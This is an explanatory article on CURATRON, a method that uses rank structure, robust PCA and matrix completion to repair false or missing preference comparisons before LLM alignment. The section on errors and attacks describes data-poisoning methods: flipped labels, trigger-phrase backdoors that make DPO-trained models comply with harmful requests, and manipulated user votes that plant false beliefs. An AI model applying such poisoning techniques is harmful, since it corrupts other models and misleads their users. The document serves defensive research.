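# CURATRON: repairing corrupted and incomplete preference data before a language model is aligned

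## What can go wrong with preference data, and what does CURATRON try to repair?

CURATRON is a method for repairing preference data before a developer trains a language model on it. Preference data records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge preferred. CURATRON fills in missing comparisons and identifies those that are wrong or falsified. Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula introduced the method in *CURATRON*, a preprint posted in March 2024. They presented a nine-page version at a workshop in Mexico City that June and last revised the long version in October 2025.

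### How developers collect and use preference data

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, and its continuations are often poor answers. Developers partly correct this with preference data. They take a prompt and have one or more models write several responses to it. A judge (a paid annotator, an ordinary user or another language model) marks the better one. Each record holds the prompt, the preferred response y_w (w for "winner") and the rejected response y_l (l for "loser").

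Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these records in two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a number, so that preferred responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model towards higher scores while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, by making this loss as small as possible over all the pairs:

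loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] )

π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training, β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to that copy, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely, relative to the frozen copy, and the rejected one less likely. If someone swaps the two responses in a record, the same loss trains the model toward the worse response. Neither method, in its standard form, has a way to detect the swap.

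### Errors, gaps and attacks

Some false records are plain mistakes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the low quality of early datasets to the weak models that wrote the responses and to crowd workers or volunteers who worked under few controls. AI judges are cheaper, but GPT-4, the judge behind several popular datasets, reaches only 86.0% accuracy on a standard test of such judgements and tends to favour its own responses. This bias is systematic, so collecting more judgements from the same judge does not average it out.

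Preference data has gaps because comparisons are expensive to collect. A set of n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which means six pairs for four responses and 105 for fifteen, and few projects pay to compare them all. Missing comparisons can distort a ranking even though they add no false data, because a response that happened to be compared only with weak ones will look better than it is.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes poisoning from annotators' random errors because the attacker deliberately chooses which labels to change, aiming for a particular target behaviour. The attacker can flip labels on existing pairs or add new pairs to the dataset. Flipping is more efficient, because an attacker who only adds pairs must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset, according to an earlier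 theoretical result cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026).

Corrupting a small share of the preference data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen phrase. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this to a small model with 1.7 billion parameters by adding the phrase to some prompts and swapping the preferred and rejected responses there. With 2% of the pairs swapped, the DPO-trained model complied with harmful requests on every test prompt that contained the phrase. Under RLHF with PPO, swapping 5% had no meaningful effect unless the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in an earlier training stage.

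The gap between the two training methods is consistent with an earlier result. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) needed to poison only 0.5% of the data to plant a backdoor under DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO-based methods.

An attacker may not need access to the dataset to corrupt it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an ordinary user who asks a model to flip a coin and state either a truth or a falsehood, then upvotes the falsehood. When such votes made up 10% of 2,000 training records, the rate at which the model chose a false claim about an invented animal on multiple-choice questions rose from 5% to 65%. That result came from a training method that learns from single up and down votes. Under DPO the rate was only about 11%, and at these data sizes the invented animal rarely appeared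 in answers to open questions.

Some poisoning leaves every comparison true. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of a dataset by rewriting preferred responses to mention a planted name, such as a car brand. Averaged over four planted names, mentions on prompts with the trigger phrase rose by under 1 to about 82 percentage points, depending on the model. A preferred response that mentions a brand may well still be the better of the two, in which case a method that corrects comparisons has nothing to correct. CURATRON addresses false and missing judgements, which are a large part of the problem, but not this kind of poisoning.

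### The pattern in clean data

Suppose that judges compare three responses, A, B and C, many times over. The preference matrix P collects the results: its entry P_ij is the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j. The Bradley–Terry–Luce (BTL) model is a simple assumption about where these probabilities come from. Each response has a single score w, and

P_ij = 1/(1 + e^−(w_i − w_j)),

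so that a higher score is better and only the difference between two scores matters. (The CURATRON paper writes the model with the opposite sign, which makes lower scores better. The mathematics is otherwise the same.) RLHF reward models and DPO both rest on this assumption already.

To get from probabilities back to scores, replace each entry p by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Write d for w_i − w_j. Then p = 1/(1 + e^−d) and 1 − p = e^−d/(1 + e^−d), the ratio of the two is e^d, and its logarithm is d. Each entry of the log-odds matrix is therefore exactly the difference between two scores. With scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, the two matrices look like this:

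| | P against A | P against B | P against C | Log-odds against A | Log-odds against B | Log-odds against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Every row of the right-hand matrix can be built from two rows, a row of ones (1, 1, 1) and the row of scores (2, 1, 0). Each response's row is its score times the row of ones, minus the row of scores. For A, that gives (2, 2, 2) − (2, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 2). The number of independent rows needed to build a matrix is its rank, so a BTL log-odds matrix has rank 2 however many responses it covers (unless all the scores are equal, in which case it is all zeros). The matrix of probabilities on the left does not reduce to two rows in this way.

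If an attacker reverses the result between A and C, the log-odds for that pair change from 2 to −2. The table is then inconsistent, because A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, which implies that A should beat C by 2. But three responses are too few to show which entry is false, since changing any one of the three comparisons could make the table consistent again. The rank doesn't reveal the attack either, because it stays at 2, the highest possible for a three-by-three table whose entries mirror each other with opposite signs.

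Adding a fourth response, D, with a score of −1, makes the error detectable, because the reversed entry raises the rank from 2 to 4. The rank alone still doesn't show which comparison is false, since the right change to any one of the six would bring it back to 2. With five or more responses, if only one comparison is false and all the scores differ, correcting that comparison is the only single change that restores rank 2. The repair relies on this redundancy among comparisons, which grows with the number of responses.

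### What CURATRON repairs, and what it leaves alone

If honest judgements fit the BTL pattern, the log-odds matrix for a prompt should have a rank close to 2, and a clearly higher rank suggests noise or tampering. Nguyen and colleagues use the rank to check the data. When a matrix fails the check, they look for one that fits the pattern and differs from the observed matrix in only a few entries, which they treat as suspect.

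The CURATRON paper covers three situations, each with its own algorithm. RORATRON is for prompts where judges have compared every pair but some results are false, as can happen when a collector puts quantity before quality. CORATRON fills the gaps in data that is sound but incomplete, which is the likely result when a collector pays for a few careful judgements. CURATRON, also the name of the whole method, handles data with both gaps and false results, as data from a large crowd of judges will often have.

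All three algorithms return a ranking of the responses, from which the developer draws new training pairs. The training method stays the same. Other defences change it. Yang and colleagues, for example, drop from DPO the pairs that would do the most harm if reversed. Repairing the data first lets the developer use the result with DPO, a reward model or a later method, and inspect the flagged comparisons before deciding what to do about them.

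However, a broken pattern is evidence of corruption only as far as the BTL assumption holds. Two groups of honest judges with different preferences can also break the pattern, while some corruption leaves it intact. For example, an attacker who raises one response's log-odds by the same amount against every rival has given that response a higher score, and the matrix still has rank 2. The method needs the false entries to be scattered and fairly few.

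### How many responses and votes real datasets hold

Whether a dataset can be repaired this way depends on the number of responses per prompt, for the reasons above, and the number of votes per pair. The number of votes matters because CURATRON estimates each entry of the preference matrix as the share of votes that one response won. With a single vote, that share is 0 or 1, so the log-odds are infinite. With three votes and a true probability of 0.73, as between A and B, the judges are unanimous about 41% of the time, which again makes the log-odds infinite. Even with ten votes, the typical error is about 0.7 when the true log-odds value is 1.

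HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 collection of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, fails on both counts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 169,352 comparisons and one annotator per prompt. Each record has only two responses, which give a single comparison, and some pair of scores will always fit it. Sanderson and colleagues swapped their 2% of pairs in this dataset, so the swaps break no pattern within any one prompt.

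*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) has more responses but uses scores instead of votes. It contains 63,967 prompts with four responses each, and GPT-4 scored all four together, from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities. The BTL formula can turn these scores into a preference matrix, but the matrix will have rank 2 by construction, whether or not the scores are right, so checking its rank can't reveal a mistaken rating. Developers who train with DPO also tend to discard most of the comparisons. Fu and colleagues, following common practice, kept only the best-scored response to each prompt and one other chosen at random. Nectar, another popular dataset from 2023, also uses GPT-4 as its judge.

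Newer human datasets have more judges per sample. Wang and colleagues had three to five people assess each of the 40,476 samples in HelpSteer3-Preference, then kept the three assessments that agreed best and removed samples where even those three differed widely. This makes the labels cleaner but discards the disagreement needed to estimate a probability between 0 and 1. Each sample also still has only two responses.

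The closest fit is Community Alignment, a dataset released by Zhang and colleagues, which has four responses per prompt and, for 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators. But each annotator only picked a favourite from the four. Someone who picks A has in effect compared A with B, C and D, but has not compared those three with each other, so pairs that include a popular response get many votes and other pairs get few. Four responses are also too few to locate a single false entry from rank alone, which takes at least five. Nguyen and colleagues also found too little public data with several judges per pair, so they used GPT-4's judgements to build the preference matrices for their language-model tests.

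## How does the repair work, step by step?

All three algorithms take one prompt at a time and rank the responses to it, using judges' votes on pairs of those responses. RORATRON is the simplest and needs a result for every pair. The other two adapt its method to data where some pairs have no result.

### From votes to a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues set out RORATRON in five steps:

1. For each pair, take the share of votes that response i won against response j as the estimate of P_ij. The estimate of P_ji is one minus that share, and each response gets 0.5 against itself.
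2. Replace every estimate p by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Use robust PCA to split the log-odds matrix into a matrix of rank 2 and a sparse matrix that holds the gross errors.
4. Turn each entry x of the rank-2 matrix back into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−x).
5. Count how many others each response beats with a probability above 0.5, and sort the responses by that count.

The conversion to log-odds has to come before the split because clean data has rank 2 only in that form. It also works on each entry separately, so a false result affects only its own cell and the mirror-image cell. Each non-zero entry in the sparse matrix from step 3 marks a comparison that may be false, because its observed result differs from the repaired one.

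Step 5 uses Copeland's rule, which some voting systems also use. It counts wins and ignores margins, so a win with 51% counts as much as a win with 99%. If step 3 recovers the score differences exactly, ignoring margins doesn't change the ranking, because the best response beats all the others, the second-best beats all but one, and so on. The choice of rule matters when the repair is imperfect. Nguyen and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that Copeland's ranking disagrees with the matrix on at most five times as many pairs as the best possible ranking does. The rule itself also doesn't depend on the BTL assumption. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that it finds the top few items about as well as any method can, whatever the underlying probabilities.

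### How robust PCA finds the false entries

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the matrix of a given rank with the smallest sum of squared differences from the data. Squaring gives gross errors a lot of weight, so they pull the fit towards them. Robust PCA is meant to remove these errors before fitting.

CURATRON builds on the algorithm in *Non-convex Robust PCA* (Netrapalli, Niranjan and colleagues, 2014), which splits the observed matrix M into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S. The algorithm first moves the largest entries of M into S. It then fits L to what remains, M − S, and compares L with all of M. Entries where they differ by more than a threshold go into S, and all the others go back into the data for the next fit. The threshold falls with each pass, so the algorithm removes the largest errors first and smaller ones once the fit has improved.

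The fitting proceeds in stages, with an L of rank 1 first, then rank 2, up to the target rank. On pass t of stage k the threshold is

β(σ_(k+1) + (1/2)^t σ_k),

where σ_k is the k-th largest singular value of M − S, a measure of how strong the k-th pattern in the matrix is, and β is a setting that the user chooses. The second term halves with each pass. What remains is tied to σ_(k+1), the strongest pattern that a matrix of rank k cannot reproduce. The stages help when some patterns are much weaker than others, because large errors would otherwise swamp the weak ones. They should matter little here. In a matrix whose entries mirror each other with opposite signs, the singular values come in equal pairs, so the two patterns of a BTL log-odds matrix are equally strong.

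People had used this kind of alternation for years without a proof that it worked, often trying several random starting points and keeping the best result. According to *Robust Subspace Learning*, a 2017 review by Vaswani, Bouwmans and colleagues, the newer, provable methods instead start from a guess that is already close to the true solution. This algorithm gets that guess by first removing large entries.

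Netrapalli and colleagues mainly wanted speed on large matrices, but speed matters little for a prompt with 15 responses. So Nguyen and colleagues allow any robust PCA method in step 3. In their experiments, they used a ready-made routine with the rank capped at 2.

### A worked example

In this example, five responses, A to E, have scores of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Judges should prefer A to E 88% of the time, a log-odds value of 2. An attacker flips this to 12%, or −2, and changes nothing else. The log-odds matrix and win counts are then as follows.

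| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | vs E | Wins before | Wins after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | **−2** | 4 | 3 |
| **B** | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| **C** | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **D** | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **E** | **2** | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without a repair, Copeland's rule can no longer separate A from B or D from E. A rule that adds up each row would do worse and put both pairs in the wrong order, because A's total falls from 5 to 1, below B's 2.5, and E's rises to −1, above D's −2.5.

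The other comparisons reveal the flip. In consistent data, every route from one response to another through a third must give the same answer. Koyuncu, Nouri and Providence (2026), in *Machine Learning Model for Sparse PCM Completion*, state this rule for ratios, which multiply along a route; log-odds add. From A to E the three routes are:

- through B, 0.5 + 1.5 = 2;
- through C, 1 + 1 = 2;
- through D, 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

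All three contradict the observed −2, and no other entry has as many conflicts. For A against B, the routes through C and D both give the observed 0.5, while the route through E gives −3.5. Every other pair that includes A or E also has two routes that match the observed value and one that doesn't. The pairs among B, C and D have no conflicts. Changing the A–E entry back to 2 removes every conflict and restores the win counts to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

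Robust PCA looks for entries that a rank-2 matrix fits badly, rather than following this logic literally and checking routes. This search can miss a gross error. An ordinary rank-2 fit to the flipped table gives about −1.84 for A against E, close to the false value, by raising A against B from 0.5 to about 1.17. The false entry then has a smaller misfit than several true ones, so the algorithm has to remove large entries before its first fit.

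Even that step is crude on a table this small. With β = 1/√n, the setting Netrapalli and colleagues used in their tests, the first threshold is about 1.42. It removes the A–E entry, but also A–D and B–E, which are correct. That leaves seven pairs to fit a rank-2 log-odds matrix, which has 2n − 3 free parameters for n responses, or seven when n is 5. The remaining data therefore has no redundancy to distinguish a good fit from a bad one. Larger tables have far more redundancy. With 15 responses, each comparison can be checked by 13 routes, one through each of the other responses.

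### How many responses the rank test needs

Gleich and Lim (2011), in *Rank Aggregation via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, point out that a matrix whose entries mirror each other across the diagonal with opposite signs always has even rank, so the rank test cannot detect an error among two or three responses. For example, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin passes the test, although no set of scores could produce it.

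With four responses, a single equation shows why the rank can reveal an error but not locate it. Write x_AB for the log-odds of A against B, and so on. The rank stays at 2 or below exactly when

x_AB·x_CD − x_AC·x_BD + x_AD·x_BC = 0.

If E replaces D in the worked example's formula, the clean values give 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 0. After the flip, the last product becomes −1 and the total is −2, so the test detects an error. Restoring A against E to 2 brings the total back to zero, but so does raising A against B from 0.5 to 2.5, which is a plausible value.

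Five responses can form five different groups of four, and each group must pass the same test. The flip makes the three groups that contain both A and E fail. Those groups have no other pair in common, so no other single change can fix all three. This holds only if the scores differ, because a flipped entry has no effect on a group in which the other two responses tie. Correcting several errors requires more responses.

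Checking routes would need three responses to detect an error and four to locate it, one fewer in each case than the rank test. The rank test is weaker because not every matrix of rank 2 is a matrix of score differences, as Gleich and Lim also note.

### Adding made-up responses

Nguyen and colleagues propose a simple way to improve the repair, which they call augmentation. Before running robust PCA, they add made-up bad responses to the matrix, such as blank or nonsensical answers. They assign probabilities to these comparisons without using a judge. Each real response gets a 0.731 probability of beating each made-up one, and made-up responses tie with each other at 0.5. Their scores range from 0 to 1, so the largest possible score difference is 1, which gives a log-odds value of 1 and a BTL probability of 0.731.

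Suppose three real responses have scores 1, 0.5 and 0, and add two made-up ones, M1 and M2. The log-odds matrix becomes:

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs M1 | vs M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **M1** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **M2** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row of the matrix is still a combination of two rows, u = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and v = (1, 0.5, 0, −1, −1), so the rank is still 2. The row for each real response is its score times u, minus v, and the row for each made-up response is −u. But the matrix no longer fits the BTL model. A beats both C and M1 by 1, so C and M1 should have equal scores under that model, yet C beats M1 by 1.

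The added entries reduce the share of suspect ones. Fifteen real responses form 105 pairs, and adding 15 made-up responses brings the total to 435. If 16 of the original results are false, their share falls from 15% to under 4%. Within a single row, the share of false entries falls only by about half, because each real response goes from 14 comparisons to 29.

Augmentation also makes the rank test stricter. With three real responses A, B and C and one made-up response M, x_AM, x_BM and x_CM all equal 1, so the formula for four responses reduces to x_AB − x_AC + x_BC = 0. This means the route from A to C through B must agree with the direct comparison, so a single made-up response is enough to turn the rank test into the route test. An error among three real responses can then be detected, and an error among four can be located, which matters for datasets with only four responses per prompt.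 The matrix contains enough information to do this, but robust PCA may not find the answer in so small a table.

The extra strictness comes from the BTL assumption, because the made-up entries contain no new judgements. If honest judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the augmented matrix will show an error where the original showed none.

### Filling in missing comparisons

CORATRON replaces robust PCA with matrix completion and otherwise follows the same steps. *When Can We Rank Well from Comparisons...?* (Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2016) introduced this method as low-rank pairwise ranking. The algorithm gives pairs without votes a placeholder of 0.5, or 0 in log-odds, and records which entries are real.

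The completion step uses OptSpace, a three-step algorithm from *Matrix Completion from Noisy Entries* (Keshavan, Montanari and Oh, 2009). OptSpace first blanks out any row or column with more than twice the average number of known entries, so that a few heavily compared responses cannot dominate. It then makes a first guess by treating the missing entries as zeros, finding the closest matrix of the target rank and scaling it up to compensate for the gaps. Finally, it adjusts that guess in small increments to reduce the squared error on the known entries alone. The zeros affect only the starting point, so a missing comparison does not count as a tie in the final fit.

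How much data this needs depends on the assumption. If the entries are exact score differences, a chain of comparisons that links all the responses is enough. Koyuncu and colleagues give an example in which item 1 is preferred to item 2 by a ratio of 3, item 2 to item 3 by 5, and item 3 to item 4 by 2. The missing ratios must then be 15, 10 and 30. Rank 2 alone does not settle them. With 2n − 3 free numbers, 15 responses need at least 27 of the 105 comparisons, against 14 for a chain. (Augmentation removes this difference too, in principle, because it forces the real entries to be score differences.)

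In practice, a bare chain of comparisons is a poor basis for a ranking. D'Aspremont, Cucuringu and Tyagi (2020), in *Ranking and synchronization from pairwise measurements via SVD*, warn that errors accumulate as one adds noisy differences along the chain. A chain also has only one route between any two responses, so a false link would go unnoticed.

### Gaps and false results together

The CURATRON algorithm runs OptSpace first and then passes the completed matrix to robust PCA, which needs a full matrix. This order creates a problem because OptSpace treats every known entry as correct, so it uses the false ones too when it fills the gaps.

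Suppose that in the worked example the comparison between A and E is flipped and the one between A and B is missing. The routes from A to B give 0.5, 0.5 and −3.5. Averaging them would fill the gap with −0.83 and wrongly put B ahead of A, leaving two false entries instead of one. OptSpace does not average routes, but it is similarly sensitive to gross errors because it squares the misfits.

A second difficulty is that OptSpace returns a matrix of whatever rank the user requests. If that rank is 2 and the result replaces the known entries as well as the missing ones, robust PCA receives a matrix that already has rank 2 and can fit it perfectly without setting anything aside. For robust PCA to be useful, the completion must either allow a higher rank or fill only the gaps and leave the known entries unchanged. The published steps of the algorithm do not specify either.

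Nguyen and colleagues also mention the option of treating missing comparisons as another kind of corruption and running RORATRON on the placeholders. This avoids spreading errors through the completion, but it discards useful information, because the algorithm has to identify which entries are wrong even where the developer knows that nobody voted.

### When a pair has only one vote

With one vote per pair, every log-odds value is infinite, so step 3 cannot run. None of the three algorithms handles this case.

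Levy, Vahid and Giryes (2018) met the same problem with a related method in *Ranking Recovery from Limited Comparisons using Low-Rank Matrix Completion*. They set a minimum for the estimates, based on the largest plausible gap between two items' scores. If scores run from 0 to 2, as in the worked example, the most extreme true probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88. A developer could replace 0 and 1 with those values, which makes every log-odds value either 2 or −2.

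The arithmetic then works, but the rank test does not. Suppose that all ten votes among the five responses are honest and the better response wins each time. For any four responses, the formula gives 2 × 2 − 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 4 instead of 0, so the matrix has rank 4 and looks corrupted even though every vote is honest. This happens because the repair relies on the margins between responses, and a single vote records only which response won, not by how much.

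Levy and colleagues also switched from minimising squared misfits to finding the scores that make the observed votes most likely, which gives more weight to pairs with more votes. RORATRON and CURATRON have no such weighting, so once the votes are converted to log-odds, a result based on three judges counts as much as one based on 300. With only one vote per pair, a developer could still get a ranking by applying Copeland's rule to the raw wins, which needs no log-odds, but the data would not be repaired.

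## What do the theorems guarantee?

Nguyen and colleagues prove two theorems about when the repair gives a ranking close to the true one. Theorem 1 covers the RORATRON algorithm, which handles data where judges have compared every pair but an attacker has falsified some results. Theorem 2 covers the CURATRON algorithm, which handles data where some pairs also have no result. Each theorem assumes limits on what the attacker can do and a minimum number of votes per pair. The paper gives these conditions as formulas, and the numerical examples here, which are not from the paper, apply them to sample values.

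### What the attacker may do

Theorem 1 limits how many comparisons the attacker corrupts, but not how far the attacker changes each one. Every response may have at most d corrupted comparisons, where

d < n/(512μ²r).

Here n is the number of responses, r is the rank of the log-odds matrix (2 under BTL) and μ is the matrix's incoherence. Within that limit, the attacker can choose any comparisons and push them in any direction, even after seeing all the honest votes.

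Incoherence measures how far the pattern in the matrix depends on a few responses. Under BTL, each response i has a weight

h_i = 1/n + (w_i − w̄)² / Σ_j (w_j − w̄)²,

where w̄ is the average score. (Statisticians know this quantity as leverage.) The weights always add up to 2, so their average is 2/n, and μ² is the largest weight divided by that average. It is therefore at least 1, and it grows when one response's score lies far from the rest.

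An extreme case shows why the theorem needs this number. Suppose response A has a score of 1 and all the others have 0. Then only A's row and column contain non-zero entries, and the matrix has rank 2 whatever those entries are, so you can't detect a change to any of A's comparisons from the rank. In this case μ² is n/2 and the limit on d is 1/512, so the theorem allows no corruption, however large n is. The limit comes from a robust PCA theorem by Netrapalli and colleagues, who give a similar example. A matrix with a single non-zero entry is both sparse and low-rank, so you can't tell whether the entry belongs to the sparse part or the low-rank part.

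Evenly spaced scores are much more favourable. They give μ² = (2n − 1)/(n + 1), which is about 1.8 for 15 responses and approaches 2 as n grows.

Lemma 2 of the paper also gives a shortcut formula for μ, which the paper credits to *When Can We Rank Well from Comparisons...?*. The printed formula contains a factor of √(n/2). That makes μ² at least n and the limit on d at most 1/1024, so it would rule out corruption for every n. The paper's own definition of incoherence gives √(1/2) instead. The extra √n is probably a misprint or a leftover from a different way of scaling μ.

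Even the corrected formula can greatly overstate μ, because it divides by the smallest distance between any score and the average. If 15 responses have evenly spaced scores, the middle score equals the average and the formula gives infinity. Corollary 1, the BTL version of Theorem 1, takes μ from Lemma 2, so it has both problems. Calculating μ directly from the weights avoids them.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

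In the theorem, error is the share of pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order. It ranges from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1 for a completely reversed one. Fifteen responses form 105 pairs, so an error of 10% means that about ten pairs are in the wrong order.

The developer first chooses a tolerable error, ε. If the attacker stays within the limit and every pair receives at least

K = 16384 μ⁴ (1 + γ) L² log²(n) (10 log n + 2 log 2) / (εΔ²)

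votes, RORATRON's ranking has an error of at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n³. Δ is the smallest log-odds value, ignoring sign, between any two responses. L is the steepest slope of the log-odds function over the relevant range of probabilities, and γ is 5 for Copeland's rule. Because K is proportional to 1/Δ², two responses of nearly equal quality make the requirement very large, and an exact tie makes it infinite.

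This is the paper's condition (5a), which assumes that the sampling errors in different cells largely cancel out. Condition (5b) does not assume this and requires n²/(4 log² n) times as many votes.

The proof has five steps:

1. The observed log-odds matrix is the sum of the low-rank truth, the sparse corruption and the sampling noise, which comes from having a finite number of votes. The corruption stays sparse through the log-odds conversion.
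2. With K votes per pair, a standard probability bound keeps the sampling noise very small in every cell.
3. The theorem of Netrapalli and colleagues then limits the total error of the repaired matrix (the square root of the summed squared errors) to ε′ + 2μ²r(7‖N‖₂ + (8n/√r)‖N‖_∞). N is the sampling noise, ‖N‖_∞ its largest entry, ‖N‖₂ its combined strength across the matrix and ε′ the numerical precision of the algorithm.
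4. A repaired comparison has the wrong winner only if its log-odds value is off by at least Δ. The limit on total error therefore also limits the number of wrong winners, to at most a share ε/6 of all pairs.
5. The true ranking disagrees with the repaired matrix on that share of pairs. Copeland's ranking disagrees with the matrix on at most five times as many, so it disagrees with the truth on at most six times as many, which is ε.

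The bound in step 3 contains no term for the size of the corruption, so the theorem holds however much an attacker changes a result. A large error goes into the sparse matrix and does not affect the low-rank one.

The argument also works for models other than BTL if some transformation of the probabilities gives a low-rank matrix. One example is the Thurstone model, which replaces the BTL formula with one based on the normal distribution.

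### How many corrupted comparisons this allows

Nguyen and colleagues say the method tolerates O(n) corrupted comparisons per response. This means the allowance grows in proportion to n as long as μ stays bounded, but the notation omits the constant, which is 1/(1024μ²) under BTL. Since μ is at least 1, the theorem covers no corruption for 1,024 responses or fewer. With evenly spaced scores, it first allows a corrupted comparison at 2,047 responses.

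| Evenly spaced responses | Comparisons per response | Corrupted comparisons allowed per response |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 0 |
| 2,047 | 2,046 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 99,999 | 48 |

Preference datasets usually have between two and a handful of responses per prompt, so Theorem 1 gives no guarantee about corruption in them. Adding made-up responses does not change this. They make the matrix larger, but they also increase μ, because the real responses then account for a larger share of the pattern than of the responses. The limit on d never exceeds n/512, where n is the number of real responses, however many made-up ones the developer adds.

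The repair may still work on small sets, because the theorem gives a sufficient condition and its constant is very cautious. Nguyen and colleagues call the attacker assumption "information-theoretically tight". Netrapalli and colleagues say more precisely that their limit is tight up to constants. If the share of corrupted entries exceeds the limit by some constant factor, there are matrices with no unique split. With only 15 responses, how much corruption the limit allows depends heavily on the constant.

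A counting argument shows how large the gap is. Suppose that honest results fit BTL exactly, with no sampling noise. Take two sets of scores that give different log-odds matrices, and group the n responses by how much their score changes from one set to the other. The smallest group contains at most half the responses, so each member has at least n/2 comparisons with responses outside the group. The two sets give different log-odds for every one of those comparisons. If both sets are to explain the same corrupted table, each of those comparisons must be corrupted under at least one set. At least one set therefore requires n/4 or more corruptions for a single response.

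So if every response has fewer than n/4 corrupted comparisons, only one set of scores can explain the data within that limit. With 15 responses, the true scores can in principle be identified even if each response has up to three corrupted comparisons. With evenly spaced scores and many responses, n/4 is about 500 times the theorem's limit. But the argument doesn't provide a fast way to find the right scores, and robust PCA may fail to find them.

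### How many votes it requires

If 15 responses have scores evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and the developer accepts an error of 10%, then μ² is 1.81, Δ is 1/14 and L is about 8.6. Even though the theorem allows no corruption in this set, condition (5a) requires 9.8 trillion votes for each pair, and condition (5b) requires about 75 trillion.

Without an attacker, far fewer votes are enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, taking the majority of about 20,000 votes per pair would pick the right winner in all 105 pairs with the same probability as in the theorem. Most of the difference comes from step 3 of the proof, where small errors in many cells can add up. To rule that out, the proof requires each log-odds value to be accurate to about 0.000007, roughly 10,000 times finer than the smallest gap between two responses. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of votes, so 10,000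 times the precision requires 100 million times as many votes.

The smallest set of evenly spaced responses in which the theorem allows any corruption has 2,047 responses. For that set, even condition (5a), the milder of the two, requires about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ votes per pair. Part of the growth in required votes comes from Δ, because more responses within the same range of scores must lie closer together.

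Earlier results for data without an attacker have much milder requirements. *Inductive Pairwise Ranking* (Niranjan and Rajkumar, 2017) lists the best known bounds for BTL as on the order of n log n pairs with log n votes each. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rajkumar, 2018) proves a guarantee of the same order for low-rank models in general. These orders leave out constants, so they don't translate directly into a number of votes for 15 responses. But they suggest that the trillions come more from this particular proof than from the difficulty of ranking.

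### How much damage the permitted attacks can do

Nguyen and colleagues motivate the repair with Claim 1, which states that a ranking made from corrupted data can have an error of O(1), meaning the error need not shrink as n grows. This error measure always lies between 0 and 1, so the claim as written is true of any ranking. The extreme example in the proof reverses every comparison in the matrix, which the assumption about the attacker forbids.

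The assumption allows only a small amount of corruption. The proof of Claim 1 shows that the share of reversed pairs is at most d(2n − 1 − d)/(n(n − 1)), or roughly 2d/n. Since d is below n/1024, that share is at most about 0.2%. If sampling noise is negligible, a developer who skipped the repair and applied Copeland's rule directly would have an error of at most six times that share, or about 1.2%. Theorem 1 therefore helps only developers who need a smaller error, and the number of votes it requires rises as the tolerated error falls.

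### Theorem 2: missing and corrupted data

Theorem 2 assumes votes on at least a constant times n log n randomly chosen pairs, where n is the number of responses. For 2,000 responses, n log n is about 15,200, less than 1% of the two million pairs. *When Can We Rank Well from Comparisons...?* reached the same order for data without an attacker, so corruption does not raise the order of the number of pairs required.

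However, Theorem 2 restricts the size of each corruption. The attacker may change a probability by at most

Δ_w log(n)/(Cn),

where Δ_w is the smallest gap between two scores and C is a constant whose value the paper does not give.

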